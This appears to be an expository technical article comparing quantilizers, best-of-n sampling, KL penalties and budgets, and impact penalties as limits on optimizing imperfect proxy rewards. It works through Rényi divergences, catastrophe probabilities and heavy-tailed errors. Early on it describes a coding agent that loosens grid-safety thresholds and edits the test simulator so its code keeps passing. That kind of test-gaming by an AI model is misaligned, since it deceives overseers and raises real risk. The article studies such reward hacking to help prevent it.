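# How quantile size, KL budgets and penalty weights correspond

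## The restraints being compared and the quantities they use

People who build AI systems seldom have an exact measure of what they want the system to achieve, so they use a substitute that a computer can calculate, such as the number of power cuts in a month or the output of a model trained on human ratings. A system that optimizes the substitute as far as it can often does damage that the substitute doesn't measure, so researchers have proposed several ways of limiting how hard it optimizes. The system can pick at random from the best few per cent of ordinary actions, or draw a few ordinary candidates and return the best one. Its objective can also include a penalty for drifting away from a trusted pattern of behaviour, or for changing the world around it. In each case, one number sets how tight the restraint is.

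These numbers come in different units, so results from one project are hard to apply to another. Suppose one team reports that a system sampling from the top 1% of trusted actions (q = 0.01) ran safely. A second team penalizes its system per unit of drift, using the KL coefficient β, and a third uses an impact weight λ. A formula may give the value of β or λ that is equally cautious, or no such value may exist.

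### The proxy score and the base distribution

The proxy score U is the imperfect utility or reward that the system optimizes in place of what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so the code keeps passing. The score improves while a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely. An agent making random edits would rarely get this far, because it would struggle to get even one change accepted. The designers could patch this loophole once they knew of it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

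Searching hard for a high score finds the places where the score is wrong. With language models, these errors tend to occur where data are sparse. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that when data are sparse, the reward model's scores for unfamiliar responses are guesses, and the language model then moves towards the responses whose scores are too high.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and weaker models to supply the proxy score. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized system has moved from its starting point, and later fell. In the model presented by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the useful amount of movement grows with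 the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the proxy, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats (the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural). A setting that was safe with a colleague's proxy score may therefore not be safe with a different one, so a conversion between settings has to hold the score fixed.

The comparison also has to hold the starting point fixed. The restraints measure departure from a trusted distribution over actions or responses, called the base distribution π0 or the reference policy. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability. For a language model, the reference policy is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. MIRI's *New paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, suggests using a set of actions weighted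 by how likely a human is to perform them as the base distribution.

How much safety this provides depends on the distribution. MIRI warns that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions already tend to be very good or very bad. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) offers an explanation of why policies with a high proxy score and a low real score can occur even at a moderate KL divergence from the base.

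### Four restraints

A q-quantilizer samples from the base distribution restricted to the top fraction q of actions, ranked by expected proxy score:

π(a) = π0(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and π(a) = 0 otherwise.

(If one action straddles the cut, it receives whatever probability is left over.)

Best-of-n draws n samples from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest proxy score:

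choose the aᵢ with the largest U(aᵢ), where a₁, …, aₙ are independent draws from π0.

A KL penalty selects the policy with the highest expected proxy score after a charge of β for every nat of KL divergence from the base distribution:

maximize E_π[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

An impact penalty lowers an action's score in proportion to d(a), the amount by which the action changes the world, or what can be achieved in it, compared with a baseline:

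maximize U(a) − λ · d(a).

The last formula contains no π0. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the penalty as a weight times the deviation of the current state from a baseline state. The baseline is often what would happen if the agent took no action, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes. This kind of baseline is a single state or course of events, whereas a base distribution spreads probability over many actions.

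Caution grows as q, β and λ rise, and as n falls. The letters vary between papers, which causes confusion. Marklund and colleagues multiply the score by λ and give the KL term no coefficient, so their λ measures optimization pressure and corresponds to 1/β. Wu and colleagues write the KL coefficient as 1/η. Krakovna and colleagues use β for the weight on impact.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

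The quantities that measure movement away from the base distribution π0 are all computed from the density ratio, which is the probability the new policy gives an action divided by the probability π0 gives it. For example, suppose there are three actions, A, B and C, and the new policy shifts probability from A to C.

| Action | Base distribution | New policy | Density ratio | Contribution to KL |
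|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 × ln 0.5 = −0.208 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 × ln 1 = 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 × ln 4 = 0.555 |

The KL divergence is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π0(a)].

Here KL(π ‖ π0) is 0.347 nats, or exactly half a bit, since one bit is ln 2 nats. Swapping the two distributions, so that the average is taken over the base distribution, gives a KL(π0 ‖ π) of 0.277 nats. Papers on language models call KL(π ‖ π0) the "reverse" KL, and β normally multiplies this version.

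A ratio cap is an upper limit on the density ratio of every action. The policy in the table satisfies a cap of 4 but violates a cap of 3, even though two of its three ratios are well below 3. A q-quantilizer has a cap of 1/q because it multiplies the probability of each action it keeps by at most 1/q.

The KL divergence and the largest ratio belong to one family. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, define the Rényi divergence of order α as

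D_α(π ‖ π0) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ π(a)^α π0(a)^(1−α),

with limits supplying the values at α = 1 and α = ∞. Order 1 is the KL divergence. Order ∞ is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. A higher order gives more influence to the actions whose probability has grown most, so the divergence never falls as α rises. For the three actions it is 0.347 at order 1. At order 2 the sum is 0.15 + 0.3 + 1.6 = 2.05, whose logarithm is 0.718, and at order ∞ the result is ln 4 = 1.386.

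These figures differ because the ratios vary across actions. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the divergence is the same at every order when the new policy only restricts the base distribution to a set of actions. It then equals minus the logarithm of the set's base probability. For example, dropping A and keeping B and C in their old proportions multiplies the probabilities of B and C by 2.5, so the divergence is ln 2.5 = 0.916 at any order.

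The Rényi divergence of order ∞ can be interpreted in terms of harm. *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (Kurri, Kosut and Sankar, 2022) includes a formula in which it equals the logarithm of the largest ratio between a non-negative function's expected values under the two distributions. If the function is a cost, the formula compares the new policy's expected cost with the base's. If C costs 1 and the other actions cost nothing, the expected cost rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and no other assignment of non-negative costs to the three actions raises it by a larger factor. The same reasoning underlies the bound that MIRI reports for quantilizers, under which a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times the base distribution's expected cost.

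Total variation measures the probability that has changed hands:

TV(π, π0) = ½ Σ |π(a) − π0(a)|.

Total variation equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event. In the example it is 0.3, because the probability of C goes from 10% to 40%. Van Erven and Harremoës leave out the factor ½ and would report 0.6, while Wu and colleagues keep it. With that factor, total variation cannot exceed 1. KL divergence and the Rényi divergences of higher order have no upper limit, and they are infinite if the new policy ever takes an action to which the base distribution gives probability zero.

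### Constraints and penalties

A designer can use any of these quantities in a constraint or a penalty. A constraint requires the divergence to be at most δ. A penalty subtracts β from the system's objective for each unit of divergence, so the system can diverge as far as the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. When the quantity is KL divergence from the base distribution, δ is the KL budget. Aouad and colleagues maximize expected proxy reward subject to a "divergence budget", and describe such budgets as the consensus recipe against over-optimization.

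If actions A, B and C have scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, the new policy raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.55, a gain of 0.3, and has a KL divergence of 0.347 nats from the base distribution. A budget of δ = 0.4 permits this policy, and a budget of δ = 0.3 forbids it. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.347, which exceeds the gain, so the system would do better to stay with the base distribution. With β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.173, and the new policy is the better choice. If the score of C is instead 1,000, the gain is 300, far larger than either penalty, but the budget of 0.3 still forbids the policy.

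Whether a constraint's rigidity is a merit depends on how well the designer can say beforehand what to avoid. Krakovna and colleagues use two cases to argue for penalties instead. In one, a robot's shortest path leads through a vase, but it can go around the vase if it takes a little longer. In the other, a robot has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, so a constraint against irreversible change would rule out the omelette however large the reward. A penalty of suitable size outweighs the few seconds saved by breaking the vase and still leaves the omelette worth making. The argument depends heavily on finding that size. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, observe that attainable utility preservation, a well-known impact penalty, comes with no principled way to choose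 the penalty weight λ to meet a given safety target.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that engineers often adjust the penalty weight β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, which makes the penalty act as a budget. In theory, penalties and budgets are linked by the Lagrange multiplier, the coefficient that turns a constraint into a penalty. At the optimum, it equals the rate at which the score rises as the constraint is loosened.

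Some familiar limits are measured from a policy other than π0. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) contrasts two reinforcement learning algorithms: trust region policy optimization, which puts a strict limit δ on KL divergence, and proximal policy optimization, which puts a fixed bound on the probability ratio of each action. Both measure change from the policy before the latest update. Many small permitted updates can move the policy far from π0, so this δ is not a KL budget in the sense used here.

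### A score that is uniform under the base distribution

Three actions are too few to compare q = 0.01 with, say, n = 100, so a more useful example has a continuum of actions whose proxy score is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base distribution. An action's score is then also its rank, so a score of 0.99 beats 99% of what the base distribution would produce. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same device for language models, treating a sample from the reference policy as a uniform random number that selects a response by its rank.

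In this example a q-quantilizer draws a score uniformly from the interval between 1 − q and 1, so the colleague's system always scores above 0.99. Best-of-n returns the largest of n uniform numbers, which is below u with probability uⁿ. A KL penalty keeps every action possible and tilts the distribution smoothly towards 1, more steeply when β is small. Assuming uniform scores loses almost no generality for quantilizers and best-of-n, because they use only the order of the scores. The assumption does matter for the KL penalty, because its effect depends on the size of the scores relative to β. The impact penalty also needs a value d(a) for each action, which the example has to specify separately.

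The designer's question has three rival answers. The first is that all the settings measure distance from a baseline, so q, n, β, δ and λ are values on one scale and a formula converts each into the others. The second is that each divergence limits a different feature of the density ratio, such as its maximum or the average of its logarithm, so two settings with the same value on that scale can give different guarantees. The third is that an impact weight is a different kind of quantity, because it penalizes changes to the world rather than how unusual an action is.

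## The case that all these settings measure distance from a baseline

Quantilizers, KL penalties and KL budgets each solve a problem of the same form, which is to maximize the expected proxy score while staying close to the base distribution π0. If so, q, β and δ differ only in how they measure closeness and how they express the limit on it. The shared form is least obvious for the quantilizer, because its definition doesn't mention distance.

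### A limit on cost is a limit on the density ratio

Jessica Taylor derived quantilizers from a concern about costs that nobody has specified. LessWrong's *Quantilization* dates her post on the result, *Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint*, to 28 September 2015.

Suppose each action a has a cost c(a), zero or more, that the proxy score leaves out. The designer doesn't know the function c, but trusts π0 and can live with the costs it incurs. Taylor therefore required that, whatever the cost function turns out to be, the new policy π should have an expected cost at most 1/q times that of π0:

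Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π0(a) c(a), for every c ≥ 0.

This condition covers infinitely many cost functions, yet it is equivalent to a simple cap on the density ratio:

π(a) ≤ π0(a)/q, for every action a.

Multiplying both sides of the cap by c(a) and summing over all actions gives the cost condition. The inequality still holds after the multiplication because no cost is negative.

Any policy that meets the cost condition must also obey the cap. To see why, suppose a policy breaks the cap at some action a*, so that π(a*) > π0(a*)/q. Let a* cost 1 and every other action cost 0. A policy's expected cost is then its probability of taking a*, which is π(a*) for the new policy and π0(a*) for the base. The new policy's expected cost is therefore more than 1/q times the base's, which breaks the cost condition.

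The same argument shows that π can never take an action to which π0 gives probability zero. If it did, a cost on that action alone would have an expected value of zero under π0 but a positive one under π, so no multiple of the first could bound the second.

The cap is strict because the condition has to hold for every cost function. The designer doesn't know which actions could do harm, so the cap has to cover every action. If the designer knew that only one action could do harm, they could limit that action's probability and let the system choose freely among the rest.

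### The best policy under a ratio cap

Under the cap, no action a can receive a probability above π0(a)/q. The policy with the highest expected score therefore gives the top-scoring action its full allowance, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The chosen actions then have a combined base probability of q, so this policy is the q-quantilizer.

A short proof confirms that no other policy does better. Let π* be the quantilizer, t the score at which it stops, and π any other policy that obeys the cap. Consider the sum

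Σ [π*(a) − π(a)] · [U(a) − t].

For actions that score above t, π* gives the largest probability the cap allows, so both brackets are at least zero. For actions that score below t, π* gives zero probability, so neither bracket is positive. Actions that score exactly t contribute nothing, so the sum is at least zero. Since π* and π both add up to 1, the terms containing t cancel, which leaves E_π*[U] ≥ E_π[U]. MIRI describes quantilization as optimal among low-cost strategies in this sense.

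The three actions in the previous section, A, B and C, have base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores 0, 0.5 and 1. With q = 0.25, the cap is 4, so C gets probability 0.4, B gets the remaining 0.6, and A gets none. The expected score is 0.7. The example policy in that section (0.3, 0.3 and 0.4) also has a largest ratio of 4, but its expected score is 0.55.

B straddles the cut because its full allowance would be 1.2 and only 0.6 is left. When several actions tie at the cut, the definition must specify how to divide the remaining probability among them. Suppose B is really two actions, B1 and B2, each with base probability 0.15 and score 0.5. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, allows any order among tied actions, so B1 may get the whole 0.6 and B2 nothing. The definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*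 (2022) divides the remainder in proportion to the base distribution, which gives 0.3 to each.

Both rules obey the cap and reach the same expected score, and the proof covers both because tied terms are zero. Sharing is the more cautious rule because it stays closer to π0. Its KL divergence is 0.970 nats, compared with ln 4 = 1.386 nats if B1 takes everything.

The cost theorem also suggests how to choose q. Carey splits an action's true value into the explicit reward U and an implicit reward that the designer failed to specify, and assumes that the implicit reward averages at least −k under human demonstrations, which play the part of π0. If the proxy never underrates an action, a q-quantilizer's expected true value is at least

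E[U] − k/q.

Taylor proved this bound and that no policy with the same largest density ratio can guarantee more. When scores are uniform between 0 and 1, a q-quantilizer's expected score is 1 − q/2. If the proxy overrates ordinary actions by k on average, the guaranteed value is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k). For k = 0.00005, the best q is 0.01, and the guaranteed value is 0.99.

The guarantee depends on the proxy erring in only one direction. Carey shows that if the implicit reward can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee. If the proxy can overrate actions by at most a fixed amount but underrate them without limit, either pure optimization or pure imitation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

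Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading proxies, such as rewarding a hopping robot for leaning forward. In the hopping task and a driving task, the proxy reward rose as q fell, as expected if q controls how far the system moves from the demonstrations. A pinball game showed no clear trend, although it was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. The quantilizers earned more true reward than agents trained to maximize the proxy in all three tasks, but only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation. These quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the top-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy in the theorem.

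### A KL penalty gives Boltzmann tilting

The system with a KL penalty maximizes E_π[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π0). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this problem with a Lagrange multiplier, here written ν, that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1:

L = Σ π(a) U(a) − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π0(a)] + ν [Σ π(a) − 1].

At the optimum, a small change in any single π(a) leaves L unchanged, so the derivative is zero:

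U(a) − β (ln[π(a)/π0(a)] + 1) + ν = 0.

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π0(a) · exp(U(a)/β) · exp(ν/β − 1).

The last factor is the same for every action, so its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1. It must therefore equal 1/Z, where Z is the normalizing constant:

π_β(a) = π0(a) exp(U(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(a) exp(U(a)/β).

If one action scores β more than another, Boltzmann tilting makes its odds against the other e (about 2.7) times what they were under π0.

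A zero derivative doesn't by itself show that π_β is the maximum. To check, rearrange the formula for π_β as U(a) = β ln[π_β(a)/π0(a)] + β ln Z and substitute it into the objective. For any policy π the result is

E_π[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π0) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The term β ln Z doesn't depend on π, and the last divergence is zero only when π equals π_β. So π_β is the single best policy, and its penalized score is β ln Z.

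For the three actions with β = 0.5, the factors exp(U/β) are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, and Z is 2.154. The tilted probabilities are 0.279 for A, 0.379 for B and 0.343 for C. The expected score is 0.532 and the KL divergence is 0.297 nats, so the penalized score is 0.384. The example policy from the previous section has a higher expected score, 0.55, but its penalized score is 0.377, because the penalty for its extra divergence is larger than the gain in expected score.

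### One family of curves

So far the quantilizer comes from a cap on the largest density ratio and Boltzmann tilting comes from a price on the average logarithm of the ratio. Taylor put both into a single objective with the Rényi divergence:

maximize E_π[U] − γ · D_α(π ‖ π0).

The coefficient γ weights the penalty on divergence from the baseline, and α determines which Rényi divergence is used. At α = 1 the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence, so the optimum is Boltzmann tilting with β = γ.

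Suppose a policy is chosen to maximize expected score minus γ times its Rényi divergence from the baseline. At order α = ∞, this divergence is the logarithm of the largest density ratio between the policy and the baseline. Among policies whose largest ratio is at most 1/q, a q-quantilizer has the highest expected score, so the optimum is a quantilizer. If baseline scores are uniform on [0, 1], the objective becomes 1 − q/2 − γ ln(1/q), which is highest at q = 2γ. A penalty weight of γ = 0.005 then gives q = 0.01. For other score distributions, a given γ may not determine a unique q.

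For values of α in between, setting the derivative to zero makes the density ratio r(a) = π(a)/π0(a) satisfy

r(a)^(α−1) = constant × (U(a) − t)

for every action that scores above a threshold t, and r(a) = 0 for the rest. The density ratio therefore grows as (U(a) − t) raised to the power 1/(α − 1). At α = 2 the power is 1, and the ratio rises in a straight line from the threshold. As α grows, the power shrinks towards 0, which gives every action above the threshold the same ratio, as in a quantilizer. As α falls towards 1, the power grows without limit and the curve approaches an exponential.

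Financial mathematicians arrived at the same family while studying worst-case losses. In *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, Pichler and Schlotter (2018) ask how large an expected loss could be if the true distribution lies within a Rényi divergence of ln(1/q) from a reference distribution. If a proxy score replaces the loss, this maximum is the highest expected score an optimizer can reach within the same divergence limit. At order ∞, it is the average value-at-risk, a standard measure of financial risk, and equals the expected score of a q-quantilizer. At order 1, it is the entropic value-at-risk, which equals the highest expected score available under a KL budget of ln(1/q). An extension, *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026), replaces the single confidence level 1 − q with a function of the outcome.

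Pichler and Schlotter also prove that, for a fixed budget, the best achievable value never rises as the order α rises from 1 to ∞. This is because a policy's divergence never falls as α rises, so fewer policies fit within the budget. The table shows the best policies for uniform scores and a budget of ln 100, or 4.605 nats.

| Order α | How the density ratio depends on the score | Scores that remain possible | Largest density ratio | Expected score |
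|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exponential | all | 272 | 0.9963 |
| 2 | straight line above a threshold | above 0.9867 | 150 | 0.9956 |
| ∞ | flat above a threshold | above 0.99 | 100 | 0.9950 |

The main argument for a single scale is that the three policies have nearly the same expected score. Once the designer has fixed π0 and U, each α defines a curve of best policies, which starts at π0 when the budget is zero and moves towards the highest-scoring actions as the budget grows. On this view, the designer chooses a curve by setting α and a point on it by setting q, β or δ.

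Setting a KL coefficient or a KL budget picks a point on the same curve. Suppose the best policy under the penalty β has a divergence of δ. No policy within a budget of δ can have a higher score, because it would then have a higher penalized score too. The quantilizer belongs to the curve for Rényi order α = ∞, but we can still measure its position in nats. A quantilizer whose cutoff doesn't split any action's probability has the same divergence, ln(1/q), at every order, so q = 0.01 is 4.605 nats for any α.

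Best-of-n obeys the same kind of limit, though it isn't the exact optimum for any of these divergences. The action it returns is one of n draws from π0, so its expected cost can't exceed the total expected cost of all n draws, which is n times that of a single draw. By the cost theorem, the density ratio of best-of-n therefore never exceeds n, which is also the cap for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

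The choice of α can still matter if this view is right. A finite α allows a slightly higher score but loses some control over individual actions, as the largest ratios in the table show. The impact weight λ is harder to fit into this view, because none of these proofs apply directly to a penalty that doesn't depend on the density ratio.

The choice of π0 can also matter more than the choice of α. Taylor imagined an AI that learns to imitate people filling in Sudoku grids but can't reproduce their reasoning. Its imitation rarely produces a correct solution, so a quantilizer based on it will rarely solve the puzzle unless γ is very low. With a finite α the system can solve more puzzles, but nothing ensures that it solves them as a person would.

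*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) already uses α as a practical setting for language models. It penalizes the Tsallis divergence, which increases with the Rényi divergence of the same order, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. For each prompt, the method samples a set of responses and estimates how densely their proxy scores cluster near the maximum. It moves α towards 2 when the scores cluster densely there and towards 1 when high scores are rare.

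The experiments compared the adaptive method with fixed settings on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using up to 1,024 responses per prompt. With best-of-n and exponential reweighting, accuracy eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising. Linear reweighting avoided the fall but stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached a higher peak accuracy than linear reweighting and lost less accuracy than exponential reweighting as the number of responses grew.

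However, their policy isn't exactly on the curve, because the penalty weight fixes the policy's threshold in advance. The exact solution for α = 2 in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) instead sets the threshold so that the probabilities add up to 1.

### Ratio limits with a smooth edge

Boltzmann tilting and quantilizers are also limiting cases of a formula that doesn't use Rényi divergence. It comes from Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning*, who maximize the expected score while keeping every density ratio r(a) between a lower limit c_l and an upper limit c_h. They add a barrier term, with a weight written here as τ, that is smallest at r = 1 and becomes infinitely steep as r approaches either limit. Setting the derivative to zero gives

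U(a) − μ = τ ln[(r(a) − c_l)/(c_h − r(a))] + τ ln[(c_h − 1)/(1 − c_l)],

where μ is the Lagrange multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1/q, the solution is

r(a) = (1/q) / (1 + exp[−(U(a) − m)/τ]), with m = μ + τ ln[(1 − q)/q].

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1/q and is halfway up at the score m. For uniform scores with q = 0.01 and τ = 0.001, m is almost exactly 0.99. The density ratio is 0.67 at a score of 0.985, 50 at 0.99 and 99.3 at 0.995. As τ shrinks towards zero, the curve becomes the vertical step of a q-quantilizer, with a ratio of 1/q for actions in the top fraction q and zero for all others.

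Another limit of the formula also supports the single-scale view. If τ stays fixed and the cap 1/q grows without bound, the solution stays on the lower part of the sigmoid, where the curve is exponential. The density ratio then becomes proportional to exp(U(a)/τ), which is Boltzmann tilting with β = τ. A designer can therefore move continuously from a KL penalty to a quantilizer by lowering the cap and then removing the barrier.

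The barrier also handles actions that fall partly on each side of the cut. Ao and colleagues give an example of two actions with base probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, where the ratios are limited to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If the better action gets the upper limit and the other gets the lower limit, the probabilities don't add up to 1. The smooth formula has a valid solution for any τ above zero.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also uses limits of 1 − ε and 1 + ε. An action's advantage is its value minus the average value of the current policy's actions. PPO's clipped objective stops rewarding an increase in a good action's probability once the ratio of its new probability to its old one reaches 1 + ε, and a decrease in a bad action's probability once that ratio reaches 1 − ε. Ao and colleagues prove that maximizing this objective is equivalent to minimizing the gap between each ratio and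 its target, weighted by the size of the advantage, with no loss once the ratio has passed the target.

PPO's target is therefore almost the same policy as the solution to the bounded-ratio problem without a barrier. That solution raises the probability of actions above the median value, whereas PPO raises that of actions above the mean. PPO's clip doesn't enforce the limit, because it only removes the incentive to push the ratio further and doesn't pull back a ratio that has already passed the limit. Ao and colleagues built a variant that does pull it back. Its reward was 3,505 against PPO's 2,498 in a simulated hopping task, and roughly matched PPO's in a swimming task, at 355 against 362.

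With a lower limit of 0, a vanishing barrier and a uniform π0, the same problem yields one round of the cross-entropy method, an older search technique. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) describes how the method samples candidate solutions, refocuses the distribution on a top-scoring percentage of them, and repeats. It also reports that when each evaluation is noisy, the method optimizes a quantile of the score rather than its expected value. A quantilizer avoids this only if it ranks actions by their expected scores, as its definition requires.

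All of these algorithms, including Ao and colleagues' variant, replace π0 with the newest policy in every round, so their limits compound. An upper limit of 1.2 per update lets an action's probability grow more than 100-fold in 26 updates. If a search keeps exactly the top 10% of its current distribution in each round, after two rounds it has kept only the top 1% of its starting distribution. A clip setting of ε = 0.2 therefore has no equivalent q or δ until the designer specifies the number of updates.

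## The case that each divergence gives a different guarantee

Two policies can have the same divergence from the base distribution π0 and nearly the same expected score without being equally safe. The expected score depends mainly on what a policy usually does, but the worst harm may come from an action that π0 almost never takes. Ratio caps and KL budgets differ most in how they treat such actions.

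### One nat and a one-in-a-million catastrophe

A ratio cap of 1/q also limits the KL divergence to ln(1/q), because a policy's Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises. A limit on the KL divergence doesn't cap the ratio, because the KL divergence is an average. A policy can give one action a very large ratio and still have a small KL divergence if it takes that action rarely enough.

Suppose one action causes a catastrophe and π0 takes it with probability p0 = 0.000001. A quantilizer with a divergence of 1 nat has q = 1/e. This caps each action's probability at e times its probability under π0, so the quantilizer takes the catastrophic action with a probability of at most 2.7 in a million.

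A KL budget of 1 nat allows far more. The catastrophe's probability p can rise furthest if the policy keeps all other actions in their old proportions, because rearranging them would use up part of the budget. The divergence then depends on only two outcomes:

KL = p ln(p/p0) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p0)].

At p = 0.0951, the catastrophe is 95,100 times as likely as under π0. The logarithm of that ratio is 11.46, but its weight in the average is only 0.0951, so it contributes 1.09. Every other action is 0.905 times as likely as under π0, and together these actions contribute −0.09. The total is 1 nat, so a policy within the budget can cause a catastrophe 9.5% of the time.

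The table shows the highest probability of catastrophe that each kind of limit allows.

| Budget (nats) | Ratio cap (order ∞) | Rényi order 2 | KL (order 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 in a million | 0.010% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 in a million | 0.033% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 0.13% | 9.5% |
| 4.605 (q = 0.01) | 100 in a million | 1.0% | 38% |

Even with a KL budget of 0.01 nats, the catastrophe can become almost 1,600 times as likely. No KL budget above zero caps the ratio, because multiplying a rare action's probability by R adds only about p0 · (R ln R − R + 1) nats to the KL divergence, and this shrinks towards zero as p0 does. If π0 gave every action at least some minimum probability, no ratio could exceed 1 divided by that minimum. This bound is little help with language models, because they give almost any particular long response a minute probability.

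### How high the catastrophe must score

The 9.5% figure is a worst case. An optimizer reaches it only if making the catastrophe more likely is the best way to raise the proxy score within the budget.

With a KL penalty of weight β, Boltzmann tilting raises the catastrophe's probability from one in a million to 9.5% only if the catastrophe scores 11.6β higher than the other actions, assuming those all score the same.

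Under a KL budget, making the catastrophe more likely leaves less of the budget for ordinary ways of raising the score. Suppose ordinary actions have scores uniform between 0 and 1, the catastrophe scores S, and the budget is 1 nat. The best policy is then a Boltzmann tilt, with β chosen to use the whole budget.

| Proxy score of the catastrophe (S) | Its probability under the best policy |
|---|---|
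| 1 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 7.6% |
| no upper limit | approaches 9.5% |

If the catastrophe scores no higher than the best ordinary action, the KL budget is nearly as protective as the ratio cap. The danger arises when the catastrophe's proxy score is two or three times the best ordinary score. A designer who could rule out such errors, for example by clipping every score at 1, would have much less reason to prefer a ratio cap, whose guarantee holds whatever the scores are.

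### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* deals with scores that have no upper bound. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Its main theorem applies when the proxy score is heavy-tailed under π0 and has a finite mean. In that case, for any target M and any KL budget ε, however small, some policy has an expected proxy score above M and a KL divergence below ε.

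The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t, where c is a constant. This adds at least c to the expected score in the limit, because each of those scores is above t. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) · ln[1/P(U > t)],

where P(U > t) is the probability of exceeding t under π0. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls to zero as t rises.

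Suppose the probability that a score exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1, which gives a mean of 1.5. A score above a million then has a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds 15 to the expected score and uses 0.0003 nats of KL divergence. Raising the probability of a score above ten million to one in a million also adds 15, but uses about 0.00003 nats. If the probability of exceeding x were instead e^(−x), the first change would use about 10 nats and add only 10 to the expected score.

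The theorem covers language models whose reward depends only on the finished text, and it also applies when the KL divergence is computed over the states a system visits instead of its actions. The outcome is especially bad when the true value is light-tailed and the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, because a small KL divergence barely changes the mean of a light-tailed quantity. The true value then stays close to the base's while the proxy score grows without limit.

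If the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, lowering β raises the expected true value without limit.

Quantilizers don't avoid the problem entirely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also considers an agent that takes a random action from those scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value falls back to that of π0 as the threshold rises, because almost every top score is due to error. A ratio cap still limits the harm at any given q, but it can't ensure that a high proxy score indicates high value.

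It's unclear how often real reward models have heavy tails. When the researchers used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. They also searched for text with an unusually high reward. If a model produced the best of these texts 1% of the time, it would use 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the expected reward by less than 0.03.

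However, light tails aren't enough to make a proxy safe. Suppose the true value is normally distributed and the proxy is accurate except for mediocre actions, where it has large, unbiased, normally distributed errors. Almost all the highest scores will then belong to mediocre actions. The researchers suspect that this kind of dependence between error and true value explains why optimizing reward models lowers true quality even when the tails look light.

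They also point out that the dangerous low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may not find them. A bounded reward would rule out the dangerous ones but can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Another remedy is to change the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a Rényi budget of any order above 1 limits the gain in proxy score when the score's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants. This includes heavy tails, where θ is below 1. The gain grows at most like (budget + constant)^(1/θ), which is a square when θ = ½.

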